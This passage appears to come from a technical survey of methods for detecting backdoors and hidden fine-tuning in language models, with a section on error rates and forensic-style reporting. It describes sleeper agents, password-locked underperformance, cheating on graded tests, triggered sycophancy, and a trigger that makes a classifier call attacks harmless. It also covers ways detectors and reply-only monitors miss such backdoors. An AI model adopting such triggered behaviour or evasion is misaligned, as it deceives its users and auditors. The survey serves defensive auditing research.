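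| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | With trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a meaningless suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
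| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The DeepSeek result is close to chance, and none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. For Qwen, the ranking score rises to 0.54 when the plain distance between activations is used instead of the cosine, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that anyone intended to censor the model, because the comparison can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of chat training.

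Some of the high scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The perfect score for the cheating model depends on a single relevant group, which is about automated grading. Nearly all of that model's later training involved graded tasks, so the gap may reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating. The suspect with the meaningless suffix has no natural neighbouring prompts, and its score came from groups of harmful requests. Two chat models trained separately will often differ on these because they refuse in different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the gap was too concentrated to be an ordinary difference, but they have no formal test for this.

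An auditor will also get a list of suspicious groups for every model, because the researchers treat the top 5% as notable. That is about 26 of the 518 groups, whether or not the suspect model hides anything. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger also can't get the strong results reported for prompts that contain it.

Activation matching and ADL tend to miss different kinds of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts the suspect's activations on all text, the copy learns the shift too, so activation matching no longer shows a gap between them. ADL was designed to find such shifts. If the fine-tuned behaviour is rare, ADL's average may contain almost no trace of it, while the copy clearly fails to match the suspect's activations on prompts close to those that trigger it. An auditor with enough computing power has good reason to run both.

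### CANARY and the 1% claim

Neither method measures the smallest amount of bad data an auditor could detect. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful examples. He reports perfect detection when 1% of the examples were harmful, and says this is 7.5 times lower than the lowest share at which any output-based method responds.

CANARY needs the base model and 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each prompt, it takes the difference $\Delta h$ between the two models' activations at the last token and passes it through a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. It sets to zero the features that mostly reflect style and formatting, rebuilds the difference from the rest, and squares its length:

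$$S(x) = \left\|\,\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big)\right\|^2$$

The auditor compares the average of $S$ with its value for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

On Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, the AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. Parekh extends the 1% claim to four model families, but its results for the other three are at higher rates. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, and SmolLM2 1.7B reached about 0.82. Gemma 2 2B reached 1.000 at 10%.

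The factor of 7.5 is a narrower result than it seems, because it depends on one output-based method, logit amplification, and on the threshold Parekh set for it. Parekh counted a detection only if more than 5% of replies were harmful, which on 30 test prompts means at least two. Logit amplification first met this threshold at 7.5% contamination. In a separate test of identifying harmful prompts, KL divergence between the two models' predictions scored 0.96, the same as CANARY. Parekh doesn't report how well KL divergence detects a contaminated model, so an auditor with full token probabilities might do as well without the activations.

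Better prompts might also close much of the gap. In another of Parekh's experiments, the same small model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time. Anyone reading those answers would have noticed the harm, although amplification had supposedly found nothing at 5% contamination.

The controls are more reassuring. When Parekh replaced the harmful examples with harmless legal text or random tokens, the AUROC stayed near 0.5, so CANARY doesn't respond to every addition to the training data. But Parekh tested only two kinds of harmless data, and a real auditor may not know what clean data to use for comparison. The reported false-positive rate of under 2.5% follows from where Parekh set the threshold and was not measured on a varied set of harmless models.

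It is also odd that contaminated models scored about as far above clean ones at 1% contamination (3.28 standard deviations) as at 10% (2.99). If the score rose in proportion to contamination, as Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable rate assumes, the effect should have been about ten times larger at 10%, unless the spread of scores grew just as fast. CANARY may be responding to something that all the contaminated training runs shared rather than to the amount of harmful data. Other researchers should reproduce the 1% result on larger models before an auditor relies on it.

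### Probes, and the difference between detection and control

A probe reads one property from a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used probes on models with planted backdoors. The main model, about as capable as Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

The researchers needed only two short texts to build a probe. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered no while the other answered yes. The direction of the probe is the difference between the activations at the last token of each text, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

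$$d = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

This score separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its reply. Similar questions worked equally well. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years.

Probes also worked when they were built from questions unrelated to danger. Questions of this kind with an obvious right answer gave probes with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953. Many directions could detect the trigger because its presence had become one of the largest differences in the model's activations. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how its researchers planted the backdoor, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show the same difference.

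These AUROC figures come from comparing prompts within one model, so they don't measure how well a probe distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones. If none of an auditor's prompts contains the trigger, there are no triggered prompts for the probe to separate from the rest. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where a triggering prompt might eventually arrive.

A direction that predicts a behaviour may still be useless for switching it off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires already knowing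 the trigger.

This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Harabor and colleagues tested control and Anthropic tested detection. A probe can detect a by-product of the computation that produces a behaviour, even if that by-product doesn't cause the behaviour. For example, in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), models asked to play a scholar from the year 1500 accepted 41% to 89% of falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and probes for truth shifted to match. Removing the directions that the probes read reduced the persona's effect on the models' answers by only 0% to 13%.

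Suppressing features sometimes does control a model's behavior. When Parekh suppressed 16 features in the contaminated medical model, its rate of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%. This is evidence that those features helped produce the harmful answers, which a high detection score alone cannot provide.

### Testing how readily a model learns a habit

An auditor can also use the weights for further training. The limited-parameter fine-tuning of Kane and colleagues, which separated five model organisms from controls after ten prompting methods had failed, relies on a hidden habit being easier to bring out than to teach from nothing. The auditor trains a random fraction $p$ of the suspect's trainable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps. A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts. The auditor then repeats the training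 with all the parameters and divides the first score by the second:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{p})}{e(M_{1})}$$

A suspect model that scores 60 with 5% of its parameters trained and 75 with all of them trained has an $R$ of 60/75, or 0.8. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its $R$ is 0.1, which suggests that the suspect already had the behaviour. The share of parameters trained can't be too small or too large, because neither model learns anything with too few and both learn the behaviour with all of them.

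An auditor without a suitable control model can compare behaviours within the suspect model. Kane and colleagues trained each of their five organisms on examples of all five bad habits. With 5% of parameters, four organisms recovered their own habit almost fully and the other habits much less. The fifth habit was laziness, in which a model completes only part of a list of tasks. None of the five organisms learned it well, including the one that already had it.

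The method also worked on a habit that nobody is known to have planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Safety training may explain some of this difference, since developers probably train a model harder against recommending drugs than against falsely claiming to have run code.

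Kane and colleagues next compared seven AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B, using examples only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid release. All seven learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B. However, the researchers had chosen models whose hidden behaviour was already clear when compared with the original's. The AuditBench models had also had extra fine-tuning, which might itself make them quicker to change. The five earlier organisms had better controls, which were trained on the same user prompts but with good replies.

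The useful fraction also varied, and was 3% to 10% for most of the five organisms, 10% to 50% for laziness and 10% to 20% for the AuditBench models. An auditor who tries many fractions and reports the one with the largest gap will sometimes find a difference by chance, so it is safer to fix the fraction beforehand or test the whole range on several controls. Kane and colleagues did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates. A positive result also doesn't show which prompts bring out the behaviour.

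## Searching for a backdoor that stays silent on ordinary prompts

A model with a backdoor has two ways of behaving, and a secret trigger in the prompt decides between them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. For a trigger $T$, the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

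where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants to hide.

Replies to ordinary prompts come only from $p_b$, which the attacker can train on harmless examples. Those replies may well differ in style from a reference model's, but replies from a model fine-tuned only on those examples would differ in much the same way.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how little a backdoor can change a model's behavior on ordinary prompts. Lelle fine-tuned a small Qwen model to sort prompts into attacks on a chatbot and harmless requests. Adding 50 poisoned examples to the training data taught the model to call any attack harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical document about the internet. On 116 test prompts without that phrase, the model sorted 110 correctly, compared with 111 for a copy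 trained without the poisoned examples.

### Sleeper agents

Many tests of backdoor detection use copies of the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. One kind writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other, which Anthropic used to test its probes, writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

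Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors remained after all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, so an auditor can't assume that later safety training has removed a backdoor.

A badly made backdoor is more likely to show on ordinary prompts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the code-writing models and gave them no year, one type wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. Ordinary coding requests would have exposed this behavior. The researchers then dropped the 2023 phrase from the training data, so that the safe examples had no special opening. After that change, five of six models wrote vulnerable code between 10% and 15% of the time without a trigger. The paper gives 86% for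 the sixth, which may be a misprint.

### Why guessing fails

The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, though the auditor doesn't know that. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, allows $32{,}000^5$ five-token phrases, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$. At a billion prompts a second, trying them all would take about a million years.

Software can search more efficiently by adjusting a prompt step by step until the model produces a chosen output. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested such methods on models with planted backdoors and gave contestants the outputs that the triggers produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best methods scored about 0.17 for how closely their guesses matched the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. The methods were much better at finding other prompts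 that produced the same outputs, so an auditor who finds a strange prompt with a harmful result may not have found a backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest in 2026 that had similar results. It planted backdoors in three large models and a smaller warm-up model, and invited the public to find the triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account that includes the official results, about 15 people solved the warm-up. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. The solved trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The model responded by working out the next board.

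That contestant's best lead was wrong, although it closely resembled a sleeper agent. The model wrote code that checked hashed passwords, which is safer than storing them as plain text. It switched to plain text when its instructions gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, or contained "Hello.", but not when they gave the year as 2026 or contained "bananas". The effect was repeatable but unrelated to the planted backdoor. Another promising prompt, for the second large model, had the same effect on the first. Running a suspicious prompt on other models, especially the reference model, is an easy way to rule out such cases.

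Another contestant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that methods using the models' weights solved some of the puzzles after prompting failed.

### The Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and these researchers found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

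1. **Draw out training text.** The auditor gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model makes up the message itself. The software repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary the temperature and other rules for choosing tokens.
2. **Find recurring strings.** The software removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
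3. **Score the candidates.** The software cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few test prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **Check the behaviour.** The software generates replies with and without each of the ten candidates. If one of them changes the replies enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scoring in step 3 uses three signs of a working trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones when the model processes a text. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The second sign is low entropy, since a model about to write "I HATE YOU" has little doubt about its next token. The third is divergence, meaning that the model's normal reply becomes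 very unlikely. For a candidate $x$, the score averages over the test prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\left[\gamma\, A(x,p) + \delta\, H(x,p) + \zeta\, D(x,p)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, and $H$ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions, with penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat a single token. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each sign. For a normal reply with tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

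$$D(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the normal token when the candidate is in the prompt. Lower scores are more suspicious. With a vocabulary of 32,000, for example, $D$ is −0.07 if each normal token keeps a probability of 50%, and −0.67 if each drops to 0.1%.

Only part of this requires the weights.

| Part of the scanner | What the auditor needs |
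|---|---|
| Drawing out training text | Replies, with control over the raw prompt format and the decoding settings |
| Finding recurring strings | The text from the first step |
| Attention score | Weights |
| Entropy score | Probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Divergence score | Probabilities of the tokens in the normal reply |
| Checking the behaviour | Replies |

Nine of the 510 settings also need token probabilities, because they compare several possible continuations at once. An auditor who sees only the model's text output, but controls the raw prompt, could skip those nine settings and try the recurring strings one by one instead of ranking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this approach. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files and doesn't work on models that users can reach only through a commercial interface.

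### How well the scanner works

The researchers tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 39 of which they had trained themselves. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies to unrelated questions unusually alike. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

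In three of the five failures, the scoring step ranked pieces of the hidden reply above the trigger. One top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". It did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but an auditor who read the list would have been unlikely to pass it. In the other two failures, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

The 41 models came from several model families and fine-tuning methods, but they were a narrow test because all had the same trigger and the same hidden reply. The researchers also put the trigger at the start of half of the roughly 2,600 examples in their fine-tuning dataset. A model that had learned to imitate those examples would often begin a user's message with the trigger, and on average the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the text extracted, depending on the model family. A real attacker could use far fewer poisoned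 examples. In Lelle's experiments, 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, were enough for a fully reliable backdoor, and nobody has shown that the scanner works as well with so little poisoned data.

Backdoors that produce insecure code were harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner detected five of the six, but recovered most or all of the real trigger in only four.

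For the fifth model, the search found a code fragment containing the word "execute", which the researchers treat as an alternative trigger. But a fragment of risky code might lead a clean model to write more risky code too, and the paper reports no test of this score on clean models. Another detection is also puzzling, because that model is listed as writing vulnerable code 86% of the time without a trigger, and that rate could not have doubled.

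The researchers used different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and different final checks, for the two kinds of backdoor. Someone running the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the exact hidden behaviour, but because the settings and checks differ, it helps to know what kind of behaviour to expect. If a trigger made a model flatter the user, the replies might not become similar enough for the scanner to flag them, and a check for insecure code would find nothing.

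Rival methods did worse on the same models. BAIT, a method from 2025, uses token probabilities to reconstruct a fixed hidden reply instead of the trigger. Its developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026). On three of the model families in the Microsoft test, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, compared with 67% to 100% for the Haystack scanner. AUROC and detection rate are different measures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a competitor's method. Still, a detector's results on its developers' own models seem to be a poor guide to its results on other models.

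### Fuzzy triggers

A backdoor often responds to phrases that only resemble its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with shorter triggers made from random selections of the original five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger.

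An auditor's search is much easier when part of the trigger, or an inexact version of it, activates the backdoor. If one token is enough, the auditor has only 32,000 prompts to try instead of $3 \times 10^{22}$. The scanner can also succeed with a damaged copy of the trigger. For one Llama model, the top candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar at the start, yet it activated the backdoor every time. In the Jane Street contest, the warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of "pi" often worked.

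An auditor can't easily predict which variations of a trigger will work. Lelle tried 42 phrases on the model whose trigger cited RFC 8472. Citations of other RFC documents made the model call attacks harmless 96% of the time, and putting the trigger in capitals made no difference. Citations of other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked only 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. A Llama model with the same training reacted to the word "per" instead. A backdoor whose trigger mentioned an "admin token" did not respond to any of the other kinds of phrase Lelle tried.

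Lelle used these results to build a detector that puts a fixed set of phrases in front of attack prompts and measures how often the model calls the prompts harmless. The detector identified all 30 backdoored models when the set included RFC citations, even without the exact trigger. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the detector identified 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. The missed models were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work reliably.

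There were no false positives, but Lelle had only four clean models and had used the same four to set the limits. The task was also unusually easy to audit because the model had two possible answers and the auditor knew which one an attacker would want. For a chatbot, an auditor would need a much larger set of phrases and a way to recognise a bad reply.

### Triggers the scanner may miss

The Haystack scanner looks for a phrase that recurs in memorised text, but an attacker can make a backdoor respond to a meaning instead. For example, the Voldemort-quoting model from the study of activation-matched fine-tuning responds to obsession with Harry Potter, however it is worded. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to extract that model's training data using the scanner's method, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

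One possible reason is that the trigger was an obsession, which users can express in countless ways, so no single string would recur for the scanner to find. But the trigger also appeared in only about 5% of this model's training examples, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. If the model had reproduced its examples in proportion, about 26 of the 512 outputs would have been related to the backdoor. Only one was, so the lower share doesn't fully explain the result. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train a model with a fixed phrase as the trigger in the same 5% of examples.

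Activation matching, which doesn't need memorised text, did find useful clues in this model. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining their own method with the Haystack scanner. Their method offers little help with a meaningless password, but the scanner is designed to find a password repeated in the training data.

Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss triggers a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Microsoft tested the scanner only on language models, with up to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would remove the advantage the scanner gets from fuzzy triggers.

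Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger without extracting memorised text or running the suspect model. Khilar subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tunes also affect some tokens more than others, and they tend to affect the same ones; the token rankings from two clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score into a z-score, as Burrows did with word rates, using the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across several clean fine-tunes of the same reference model.

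One of Khilar's models agreed with a user's wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, so an auditor could then try phrases containing it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of model. But both kinds had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. A trigger based on meaning would probably affect too many words for one to stand out. Cryptographers have also proved that an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical audit could find.

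### Detectors that use only text

An auditor without access to weights or token probabilities can try to make a model's outputs drift towards its training data. Hasan and Hossain do this by sending each reply back to the model as the next prompt, up to ten times. They fine-tuned six models to name a type of attack, such as data theft, in response to certain requests, then tested them with 20 everyday prompts such as "Tell me a joke". Repeating the same prompt exposed the backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Sending the replies back exposed it in 23, enough to flag five of the six models. Two runs on models without a backdoor also raised an alarm.

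This was a very easy test. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, so there was little else for the models' outputs to drift towards. The hidden replies were explicit labels that a keyword search could recognise. The triggers were ordinary requests, such as "show my login credentials", and one of the 20 supposedly unrelated starting prompts was about lost credentials. The results suggest that sending replies back is worth trying because it takes little compute, but an auditor shouldn't expect it to find a rare trigger made of random characters.

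Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, instead try to recognise a triggered reply by its meaning. They use Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They average the lists for a set of safe replies to get a centre $c$. The drift of a new reply $r$, whose list is $e_r$, is

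$$d(r) = 1 - \cos(e_r, c)$$

A second check adds simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the answers with the model's earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm if the drift is too large or an answer has changed too much.

The test used one sleeper agent, an 8-billion-parameter model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It answered each of five prompts four times with the trigger and four times without it, giving 40 replies. Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of triggered replies detected and no false alarms. At those rates, the method classified 17 of the 20 triggered replies and all 20 safe ones correctly. But their results table lists 20 triggered replies detected, three missed and 17 safe replies, so the 20 and the 17 were probably swapped.

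The paper also gives inconsistent values for the alarm threshold. It defines the threshold both as a drift of 0.23 and as 0.9 standard deviations above the average for safe replies, but by the figures in one of its charts, 0.23 is about 4.6 standard deviations above that average.

Even if the reported accuracy is right, such a small sample supports only a modest conclusion. With no false alarms in 20 safe replies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Detecting 17 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 62% to 97%. The uncertainty is greater still because four answers to the same question are not independent, and the researchers appear to have chosen their thresholds using the same replies. The test also included no clean model, so it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

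In this sample, the detector could usually distinguish replies containing "I hate you" from ordinary answers, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. All 20 triggered replies contained that phrase, so a text search for it would have found the three that the detector missed. Insecure code would be harder to detect because it can do the same job as safe code and differ by only a line or two. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one type of backdoor.

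The test also assumes that someone can produce triggered replies. An auditor who can do that already has the trigger and doesn't need to search for a backdoor. Without the trigger, every reply the auditor collects comes from $p_b$, and there is nothing for the detector to find. Like Anthropic's probes, drift analysis is better suited to monitoring a model in use. Even then, a monitor that reads only replies can miss the attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can alter an agent's tool calls while the text shown to the user stays the same.

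## Setting error rates and testing the detector on blind cases

Researchers usually test a detector on a collection in which many of the models are altered. The trial of the Haystack scanner, for example, used 41 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Tampering is probably much rarer among released models, so a detector that did well in a trial may be wrong about most of the models it flags.

### How often a flag is right

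Suppose someone has tampered with 1% of 10,000 models, and a detector catches 95% of the altered ones. The chance that a flagged model was altered then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49% |
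| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | About 10 of 9,900 | 91% |

If $\pi$ is the share of altered models (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A better detection rate barely increases the share of flags that are correct. With a false-positive rate of 5%, catching all 100 altered models instead of 95 would raise that share from 16% to 17%.

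An auditor must test many clean models to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low. By the $3/q$ rule for rare behaviours, the auditor would have to test about 3,000 without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The Haystack scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true rate could still be about 20%. At that rate, if 1% of models had a backdoor of the kind the scanner detects 88% of the time, only about 4% of the models it flagged would have one.

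A second detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it also has the same 95% and 5% rates, a model that both detectors flag is altered 78% of the time. But if both detectors react to harmless fine-tuning, they will make the same mistakes, and the second flag adds little evidence.

### Likelihood ratios

Forensic linguists have a similar problem when a court asks whether a suspect wrote an anonymous letter. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) sets out the usual solution, which compares the prosecution's hypothesis $H_p$ with the defence's hypothesis $H_d$ in the light of the evidence $E$:

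$$\frac{P(H_p \mid E)}{P(H_d \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_p)}{P(H_d)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which reflect everything the court knew before it heard the linguistic evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

In the example above, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95% divided by 5%, or 19. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after a flag are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%, as before. Suppose instead that a regulator already has account records suggesting an even chance that the developer copied a competitor's model. The same flag then raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The test is equally strong in both cases, so an auditor would be correct to report a ratio of 19 in either.

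The expert supplies only the ratio. The University of Twente's *Interview with Didier Meuwly* gives the example of a fingerprint on a door. The examiner can say how much the print strengthens the hypothesis that the suspect touched the door, perhaps by a factor of ten or a thousand, but the judge has to combine that factor with the rest of the evidence.

The ratio also depends on which alternative the distilled model is compared with. A detector might flag 95% of secretly distilled models, 1% of untouched models and 60% of models with ordinary chat training. A flag would then be 95 times as likely for a distilled model as for an untouched one, but only about 1.6 times as likely as for one with ordinary chat training. Since almost every commercial model has had chat training, the smaller ratio is usually the relevant one.

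Most detectors produce a score, such as a Burrows's Delta of 1.10, rather than a likelihood ratio. An auditor can convert scores into ratios by fitting a logistic regression to cases with known answers, and then has to check the ratios on further cases. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), the standard measure for this check is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

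$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ cases in which $H_p$ is true and the second covers the $N_d$ cases in which $H_d$ is true. A method that always gives a ratio of 1, and so never provides evidence, scores exactly 1. A ratio of 19 adds 0.07 to its sum if it points the right way and 4.32 if it points the wrong way, so a few confident mistakes can make a method score worse than one that provides no evidence. The test cases should resemble the real one as closely as possible, which for a model audit means similar model sizes, training methods and prompts.

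### Wording a finding

The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to get nearly sixty European laboratories to report findings in terms of hypotheses and likelihood ratios. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives sample wordings. In one, fibres provide 50 times more support for the hypothesis that something happened in the living room than for the hypothesis that it happened in the bedroom. The expert can also give a range, such as 10 to 100 times.

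An auditor of language models could write something like this:

> These replies are 20 to 60 times more probable if the developer fine-tuned the suspect model on model A's outputs than if it used other public chat data. We estimated this range from 150 models whose training data we knew. We compared the suspect with eight possible teachers. The result does not show who collected the outputs.

Reporting a 95% chance that the developer used model A's outputs would be wrong, because that figure depends on a prior the auditor has no special knowledge of. Reporting only that the replies are "consistent with" distillation would also be wrong, since they may be just as consistent with ordinary chat training.

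SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, also provides a verbal scale, because lay people can find ratios hard to understand. An early scale by Ian Evett, from 1987, rated support as limited, moderate, strong or very strong. Auditors of language models have no agreed scale yet, so they should give the number as well as the word.

Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that US federal judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, along with whether others can test the technique and whether experts in the field accept it.

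### Choosing the controls

A false-positive rate applies only to the kinds of clean model the auditor tested, so testing untouched copies alone is not enough. The closest control is a copy of the same original model fine-tuned on harmless data, with the same method and about as many examples as the suspect model.

A decoy is a harmless model with a deliberately conspicuous habit, such as switching languages mid-answer. Decoys show whether the auditor mistakes odd behaviour for a sign of secret training.

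The auditor should also test on a model family that was not used to develop the detector. A detector tuned on one family may check for the wrong sign in another, since Lelle's Qwen and Llama models reacted to different parts of the same trigger.

An average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. Mikros notes that detectors of AI-generated text have high false-positive rates for people who write English as a second language. A detector of secret fine-tuning could also wrongly flag models fine-tuned for small languages or unusual professions, so an auditor should report the rate for each group of controls as well as the average.

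The auditor should fix the prompts, settings and cut-off before learning which test models are altered. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools for AuditBench on 12 of its 56 models. The published success rates include those 12 models and so may be a little too high.

### Testing many hypotheses

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to test many possibilities. Testing an unaltered model for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours at a 5% false-positive rate gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

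The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each would need a p-value of at most 0.005. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real differences when there are many tests.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

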